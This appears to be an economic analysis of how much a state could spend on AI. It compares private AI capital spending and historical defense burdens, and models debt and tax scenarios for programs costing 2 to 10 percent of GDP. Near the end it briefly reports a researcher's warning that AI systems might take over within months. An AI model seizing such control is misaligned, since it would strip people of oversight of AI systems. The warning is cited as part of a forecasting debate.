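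The companies may not be able to pay for this out of their own earnings. The combined free cash flow of the four largest, which is the money left from their operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at three of them. They will probably have to borrow more if spending keeps rising faster than revenue. They have also made commitments that are hard to withdraw, including $924 billion of future purchases by Google alone.

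### Effects on the American economy

The AI buildout has raised American output less than its size suggests, because much of the equipment is imported. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without it, and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. This is one model's estimate, but the national accounts are consistent with it. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculated that in the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from GDP growth as investment in computers and software added.

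Imports also spread the work of production across other countries' factories. A state that could not buy chips with its own currency might face a balance-of-payments crisis like Britain's at much lower spending.

There are already signs that AI spending is crowding out other investment. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter while home building shrank by 3.3 percent, a decline that Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed to competition from data centers. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reported that construction of buildings other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025 and that companies in several regions could not find enough construction workers. Prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13 percent.

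Deportations have also held back other building by reducing the number of construction workers. Long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point over the past year. Many economists blame AI spending for most of that rise, but Baker suspects that investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Still, the American economy was already near full employment, and in those conditions AI spending of even 2.5 percent of GDP seems enough to displace other building.

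### Public commitments

Berg and Ho noted that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. The recommendation came with no funding. The $500 billion Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced two months later, is a private investment.

Public programs for chips and computing centers have been far smaller than private spending. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, or 0.2 percent of that year's GDP. China set up its third national semiconductor fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about 0.25 percent of its annual GDP. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories, large computing centers for training models, will cost a few tens of billions of euros, less than 0.2 percent of the EU's annual GDP,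 and private investors will provide part of the money.

These sums are all spread over several years, and much of the chip money is unrelated to AI. They also leave out a good deal of public spending on AI, such as classified military work and, in China, investment by local governments and state-owned companies. But if each program ran for five years and the true totals were five times as high, annual spending would still be less than the 0.4 percent of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

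### The caps that private spending has passed

The five American companies together reached Apollo's peak share of GDP in 2024 and passed it in 2025, and in 2026 they are spending about three times that share. Individual companies have also passed the Manhattan Project's peak share, though none has yet reached Apollo's 0.8 percent. Meta's planned spending for 2026 is about 0.44 percent of American GDP, Microsoft's 0.54, Google's 0.63 and Amazon's 0.70. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but its cloud computing division accounted for about 65 percent of its capital spending in the third quarter. At that rate, the division alone is spending about 0.45 percent of GDP.

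Cotra's cap on a training run almost certainly still holds. A run at 1 percent of American GDP would cost $315 billion, more than any of these companies will spend on all its data centers, chips and buildings in 2026. The industry as a whole is spending well over the 1 percent a year that Cotra allowed for one project. If the estimates are right, its spending since 2025 will have passed the project's total of 5 percent of GDP by the end of 2027. But that money is divided among competitors who each train their own models.

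Davidson's cap is much further away. The $800 billion that the five companies plan to spend in 2026 is about 8 percent of the $10 trillion limit, and other companies and countries would have to spend the remaining $9.2 trillion to reach it. But Davidson underestimated the speed of growth. The companies' capital spending rose by 69 percent in 2025 and is roughly doubling in 2026, whereas Davidson expected the supply of chips to grow by 22 percent a year after a "wake up". Higher chip prices account for some of the difference, and part of the growth came from giving AI a larger share of existing chip production, which cannot continue indefinitely.

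## What the record implies for a ten-year AI program

The five American companies that invest most in AI are spending about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2026, roughly a quarter of what defense took in the 1950s. A state that wanted to spend much more would find precedents in these defense burdens:

| Case | Average burden, % of GDP or GNP | Years held | Main financing | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
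| United States, 1942–45 | 32.5 | 4 | Borrowing and large tax increases | Victory |
| United States, 1951–60 | 10.8 | 10 | Taxes | Cuts after Korea, then economic growth |
| Soviet Union, 1960–89 | about 15 | 30 | State control of prices, pay and consumption | Gorbachev's cuts, during an economic crisis |
| Britain, 1951–57 | about 7.5 | 7 | Taxes | Pressure on the pound and the end of conscription |
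| Israel, 1967–84 | range of about 15–35 | 18 | Taxes, borrowing, American aid and inflation | Peace with Egypt, then economic growth |
| Russia, 2022–26 | a little over 6 | 5 so far | Savings, borrowing, taxes and benefit cuts | Continuing |

All of these governments were fighting a war or preparing for one. None kept its burden high because it expected the spending to make the country richer, though that expectation is a common argument for spending heavily on AI.

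The cases differ most in how governments paid. Russia has had more economic trouble spending 6 or 7 percent of GDP on defense than the United States had spending over 10, so the size of a burden is a poor guide to whether a state can sustain it. Only three of these burdens lasted ten years or more, and each had unusual support. The United States had cheap credit and few other commitments, the Soviet government could dictate what households consumed, and Israel had a rich ally.

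### A program at 2, 5 and 10 percent of GDP

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget projections for the US Congress. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) put federal debt held by the public at $32.1 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 100.6 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Suppose the government ran an AI program from 2027 to 2036 and left the rest of the budget as CBO projected it in February.

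| Program, % of GDP | Yearly cost at 2026 GDP | Cumulative burden, % of a year's GDP | Rise in federal receipts if taxes pay for it all | Debt in 2036 if the government borrows it all, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 120 |
| 2 | $640 billion | 20 | 11% | 141 |
| 5 | $1.6 trillion | 50 | 29% | 173 |
| 10 | $3.2 trillion | 100 | 57% | 225 |

The debt figures assume that the government pays 5 percent interest on what it borrows for the program. Because GDP grows over the decade, the largest program would cost about $40 trillion in total.

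A 2 percent program would raise federal receipts from 17.5 to 19.5 percent of GDP, which is high but has precedent. In *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which covers 1934 to 2005, receipts peaked at 20.9 percent in 1944 and reached that level again in 2000. A 5 percent program would raise receipts to 22.5 percent, and a 10 percent program would raise them to 27.5 percent.

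Wages and salaries come to 42 percent of GDP, so funding the program with a new tax on all pay would take a rate of about 5 percent for the smallest program, 12 percent for the middle one and 24 percent for the largest, assuming nobody works less because of the tax. If the government used the income tax instead, it would have to collect more than twice as much income tax as it does now to fund the largest program.

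Borrowing would postpone the tax increase, but at 10 percent of GDP a year it would raise the debt to about twice its record level, or 225 percent of GDP. Each extra percentage point of interest would then eventually cost more than 2 percent of GDP a year, not much less than the United States now spends on defense. Lenders would probably demand higher rates well before the debt got that high, so 225 percent is likely an underestimate.

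Governments have usually combined taxes and borrowing. In the Korean War, higher taxes covered about half of the increase in the defense burden. If they covered half of an AI program costing 5 percent of GDP a year, receipts would rise to about 20 percent of GDP, just below the historical peak, and debt would reach about 146 percent of GDP in 2036.

The program would also come on top of defense spending, which is 2.8 percent of GDP. An AI program costing 10 percent of GDP would bring the total to 12.8 percent, a level the United States has exceeded since 1946 only from 1952 to 1954. If a fifth of the program's funding came out of private investment, annual growth would be about 0.2 percentage points lower at first, not counting any output the AI added.

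### Why the 1950s budget had more room

In 1955 defense took more than three-fifths of all federal spending. In 2026 it takes about an eighth.

| % of GDP | 1955 | 2026 | 2036 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 10.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| All other spending, including interest | 6.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Receipts | 16.5 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Deficit | 0.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Debt held by the public | 57.2 | 100.6 | 120.2 |

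The federal government collects only slightly more of GDP than it did in 1955, but it has promised most of that revenue to recipients of Social Security and health benefits. In 2026, Social Security pensions take 5.2 percent of GDP and the major health programs take 6.0 percent. The combined 11.2 percent is more than defense took in 1955, and CBO expects it to reach 12.6 percent by 2036 as the population ages. Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest health programs, did not exist in the 1950s.

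Discretionary spending, which Congress must approve every year, is 5.9 percent of GDP and includes nearly all defense spending. If Congress eliminated all of it, including the armed forces, air traffic control and medical research, it would free up little more than half the money needed for an AI program costing 10 percent of GDP. The rest of the budget is interest and benefits that continue unless Congress changes the law. The House Budget Committee (2026) noted that CBO projects these will grow from 75 percent of spending in 2026 to 80 percent in 2036.

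The Korean War build-up was also easier because veterans' benefits and aid to Europe were already declining. No spending program of that size is due to expire now.

The level of debt matters less than the budget balance in comparing the 1950s with today. Debt was 80 percent of GDP in 1950 and fell over the following decade, when receipts exceeded non-interest spending by roughly 1 percent of GDP. In 2026 receipts fall short of non-interest spending by 2.6 percent of GDP. The difference between the two balances is 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the smallest AI program would cost, and the government would have to close it before it could repeat the experience of the 1950s.

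Interest rates are also less helpful. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, reported that the government paid an average of 3.53 percent on its debt in fiscal 2026, while GDP in dollars grew by about 6 percent. Growth above the interest rate holds the debt ratio down, as it did in the 1950s. Rapid growth continued into the summer, at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This advantage may not last, because CBO's figures imply average growth of only about 3.9 percent a year to 2036, and by October the government was paying more than 5 percent on new ten-year bonds. About a third of the debt held by the public falls due within a year, and the government must refinance it at current rates.

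CBO had expected a ten-year rate of 4.1 percent in 2026. If rates stay about one percentage point above its forecasts, yearly interest costs will reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP, by the end of the ten-year projection, according to an estimate Ma quotes from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. CBO had projected $2.1 trillion.

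The fiscal 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion, not the $1.85 trillion projected in February, partly because the government had to refund $145 billion of tariffs after losing a Supreme Court case, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reported. CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) had already put total deficits over the next decade at $24.4 trillion. A 5 percent AI program paid for by borrowing would add about $20 trillion, before interest.

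Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that growth of 3 percent a year would let the country grow out of its debt seems too hopeful without changes to the budget. Even at that rate, with inflation of 2 percent and the average interest rate still at 3.5 percent, the deficit before interest is so large that the debt ratio would rise by about one point a year.

### Chips and buildings

Equipment that wears out quickly makes a long program very different from a short peak. Berg and Ho write off AI chips over four years. Suppose a state spends $100 billion a year on chips and retires each one after four years:

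| Year | Chips bought, $ billion | Chips retired, $ billion | Chips in service, at cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

If a state spends $100 billion a year on chips that last four years, all spending from the fifth year on goes to replacement. Over ten years, replacement takes $600 billion of the $1,000 billion spent. If spending grows with GDP, at 3.9 percent a year, replacement still takes about 86 percent of the fifth year's budget. The four-year life is an accounting convention, and many chips will run longer. With a six-year life and flat spending, replacement would take 40 percent of the ten-year total.

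Replacing old chips adds compute because newer chips are better. Berg and Ho assume a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year. At that rate, replacing a four-year-old chip at the same price gives almost three times as much compute, and a steady budget raises total compute by 30 percent a year. The gain will be smaller if computer prices keep rising as they did in 2026.

We can use the same assumption to compare two programs that each spend $1,000 billion on chips, one over three years and the other over ten. At the end of the third year, the short program has 3.3 times as much compute as the long one. The long program reaches the short program's peak in its seventh year and has 2.2 times that peak by its tenth. By then the short program has no chips left in service unless someone has paid to replace them. The short program therefore suits a state that needs as much compute as possible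 by a certain date, while the long program suits one that expects a lasting competition.

Power plants and data center buildings last for decades, so steady spending on them adds capacity throughout the ten years. But they are cheap compared with the chips. Berg and Ho estimate that gas plants for a 7.4-gigawatt project would cost about $8 billion, while the project would cost $244 billion a year. They put hardware at about 80 percent of total costs. If the other 20 percent all went to things that last, a state that spent 10 percent of GDP each year for ten years would spend a full year's GDP in total and end with equipment that had cost about 52 percent of a year's GDP.

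Defense has large recurring costs too, because soldiers need pay every year. But a government can stop buying ships and aircraft and keep using the old ones for years. If it stopped buying chips, it would lose most of its compute within about four years. Even before then, it would fall behind a rival that kept buying. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) see a similar danger for private companies. They warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that short reinvestment cycles, combined with uncertain demand, could become a risk to the wider economy.

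### Is defense a fair ceiling?

Defense is the closest precedent in scale and kind for a large AI program, and in both cases voters cannot easily judge what they get for the money. If fear of a nuclear-armed rival persuaded Americans to spend about a tenth of economic output on defense, they would probably not spend more than that on AI unless they feared something comparable.

The Cold War ceiling is a reasonable argument about what voters will accept, but it does not establish an economic limit. American governments chose to stop at about 10 percent of national output, and the Soviet Union spent about 15 percent for thirty years with a much poorer economy. Americans today produce several times as much per person as in 1955, so they could give up a tenth of that and still live far better than the people who paid for the early Cold War.

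The ceiling could be lower if voters care more about total government spending than about the cost of any one program. Total federal outlays never exceeded 20.4 percent of GDP in the 1950s. Adding an AI program costing 10 percent of GDP to the 2026 budget would bring them to 33.3 percent, a level the United States has exceeded only in the Second World War. The American record gives this possibility some support, because civilian government spending rose after the 1950s by nearly as large a share of output as defense spending fell. Voters may have accepted changes in what the government bought more readily than growth in its overall share of output.

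If so, the United States could return to a burden of 10 percent only by cutting pensions and health care, or by persuading voters to accept a permanently larger state. Many European countries already collect far more in tax than the United States does, so the second course is economically possible. But they built up those taxes over decades, mostly in exchange for household benefits.

### AI as an investment

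Most defense spending produces nothing a country can sell. AI might raise output enough to pay for itself, in which case defense burdens would set the ceiling too low. We can calculate how large the gain would have to be.

Suppose a state borrows a fixed share of GDP every year, pays interest by borrowing more, and starts to benefit only when the program ends. If the economy does not grow in the meantime, the permanent gain that would cover the interest from then on is:

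*required gain = yearly share of GDP × [(1 + interest rate)^years − 1]*

A program that borrows 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years at 5 percent interest builds up a debt of about 126 percent of GDP. Interest on that debt is 6.3 percent of GDP a year, so the program must permanently raise output by about 6.3 percent to cover it. A program costing 5 percent of GDP a year needs half that gain. For the larger program, the required gain falls to 3.4 percent of GDP at 3 percent interest and rises to 9.7 percent at 7 percent.

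This calculation assumes the whole gain is available to pay the interest. That is the right test of whether the country as a whole comes out ahead, but a government receives only part of any increase in output. At the current share of 17.5 percent, the gain would have to be much larger for the program to pay for itself without a tax increase. Ordinary economic growth, however, makes the debt easier to carry.

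| Permanent gain in output needed | No other growth | GDP growing by 3.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| If the whole gain can pay interest | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| If the government collects 17.5% of the gain | 36% | about 6% |

In the column with growth, the program's debt stays constant as a share of GDP rather than in dollars. The result depends on the small difference between the interest rate and the growth rate, so it could easily be several times higher.

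If the gain depends on keeping the same amount of compute running, the state must also keep replacing worn-out hardware after the ten years are over. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, this would cost nearly 3 percent of GDP in the first year after the program and less each year after that. The initial gain would then have to be about 9 percent instead of 6.3 percent. A gain from discoveries, such as new medicines or better materials, would not have this cost.

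Estimates of what AI will add to output vary widely. Wachter and Wachter reasoned that companies would not invest so much unless they expected matching profits, and inferred extra GDP growth of between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. They contrast this with economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Acemoglu's figure is too low to repay even the smallest program without other growth, although it predates most of the recent progress in AI. The newer range starts just below what the largest program needs and extends far above it.

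Most of that gain would come without a state program, however, because private companies are already investing. The government could credit the program only with the gain its own spending added, which might be small if it bought chips that companies would otherwise have bought, or hired their researchers. State spending is easier to justify for projects whose benefits companies cannot sell, including much safety research.

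Data centers may pay back quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that, at early 2026 prices and rates of use, services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. That return depends on paying customers, and a program for military or basic research would have few.

The investment argument supports spending more than a comparison with defense would suggest, if the expected return is high enough. It helps less with financing, because the government would have to get most of the money from taxpayers and lenders who might not share its optimism, before anyone knew how large the return was.

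### What defense money bought

Cold War defense spending may be too high a ceiling for an AI program, because much of the money went to soldiers and standing forces. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, the single technical programs that people usually compare with AI, each took less than 1 percent of GDP every year.

EconoFact's *U.S. Defense Spending in Historical and International Context* (2024) reports that the Department of Defense requested almost $850 billion for fiscal 2025, about 3 percent of GDP. Personnel accounts for nearly half of defense spending. The request included about $170 billion for buying equipment and $143 billion for research, development and testing, which together come to roughly 1.1 percent of GDP. If the budgets of the 1950s had been split the same way, only about 4 percent of GDP would have gone to equipment and research. The true share may have been higher, because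 conscripts cost less than today's volunteers.

A government can also expand an army faster than a research program. It can draft a million people within a year or two, but training a million chip designers would take longer. It would be years before chip factories could fill orders worth several percent of GDP, so much of the early spending would only raise prices.

Many people also depend on defense spending. EconoFact counts 1.3 million active-duty troops, 800,000 reservists and 750,000 full-time civilian employees, in addition to contractors. Members of Congress have bases and factories in their districts to protect. A data center employs few people once it is running, and foreign factories make much of its equipment. An AI program that cost the same would probably have fewer voters defending it when Congress looked for savings.

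These are serious objections to a program of 10 percent, but the small technical programs are not a good ceiling either. A large AI program would be a collection of projects, including power plants, chip factories, data centers and research laboratories, much as defense is. In 1943 the United States spent 30 percent of its output on military equipment and construction alone. Private AI spending has reached about three times Apollo's peak share without any government program. The objections are therefore much stronger against a rapid increase to 10 percent than against a program that starts near today's private spending and grows over several years.

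### If the decisive period is short

A record of ten-year burdens would matter little if AI development reached its decisive stage within two or three years. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, now thinks this is likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

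Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. Most of their simpler calculations, which extend recent trends, place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

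AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in a short time. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half closer. Others also disagree about the new dates. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) collected reactions that ranged from skepticism to a warning by the safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A government could reasonably treat a decisive period before 2030 as a serious possibility while doubting any particular year.

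For a program that short, the peak burden a state can reach matters more than the burden it can sustain, and the peak is much higher. American defense spending rose from 1.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 37 percent in 1943. Borrowing is also easier to justify when the spending will soon end. Borrowing 10 percent of GDP a year for three years would add about 30 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio, less than half as much as the Second World War did.

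But a state cannot turn money into working data centers immediately. Berg and Ho cite research finding that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. Data centers can be faster. xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, though even 16 months would normally be very quick for such a project. If the decisive year were 2027, new spending would arrive too late to make much difference, and the government would get more from taking over or pooling chips that companies already had.

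The longer record could matter even if these forecasts are about right. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to do so. An agreed pause could stretch two years into ten, with heavy spending on safety research and on checking that rivals kept their promises. Automating research also would not immediately automate the rest of the economy, because robots, factories and power plants would take years to build. A faster-growing economy might find them easier to afford, though.

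A state that is unsure how long the period will last does not have to commit to every part of a program for ten years. It could set its chip purchases one or two years at a time, but start early on power plants and buildings, which are slow to build and keep their value for decades.
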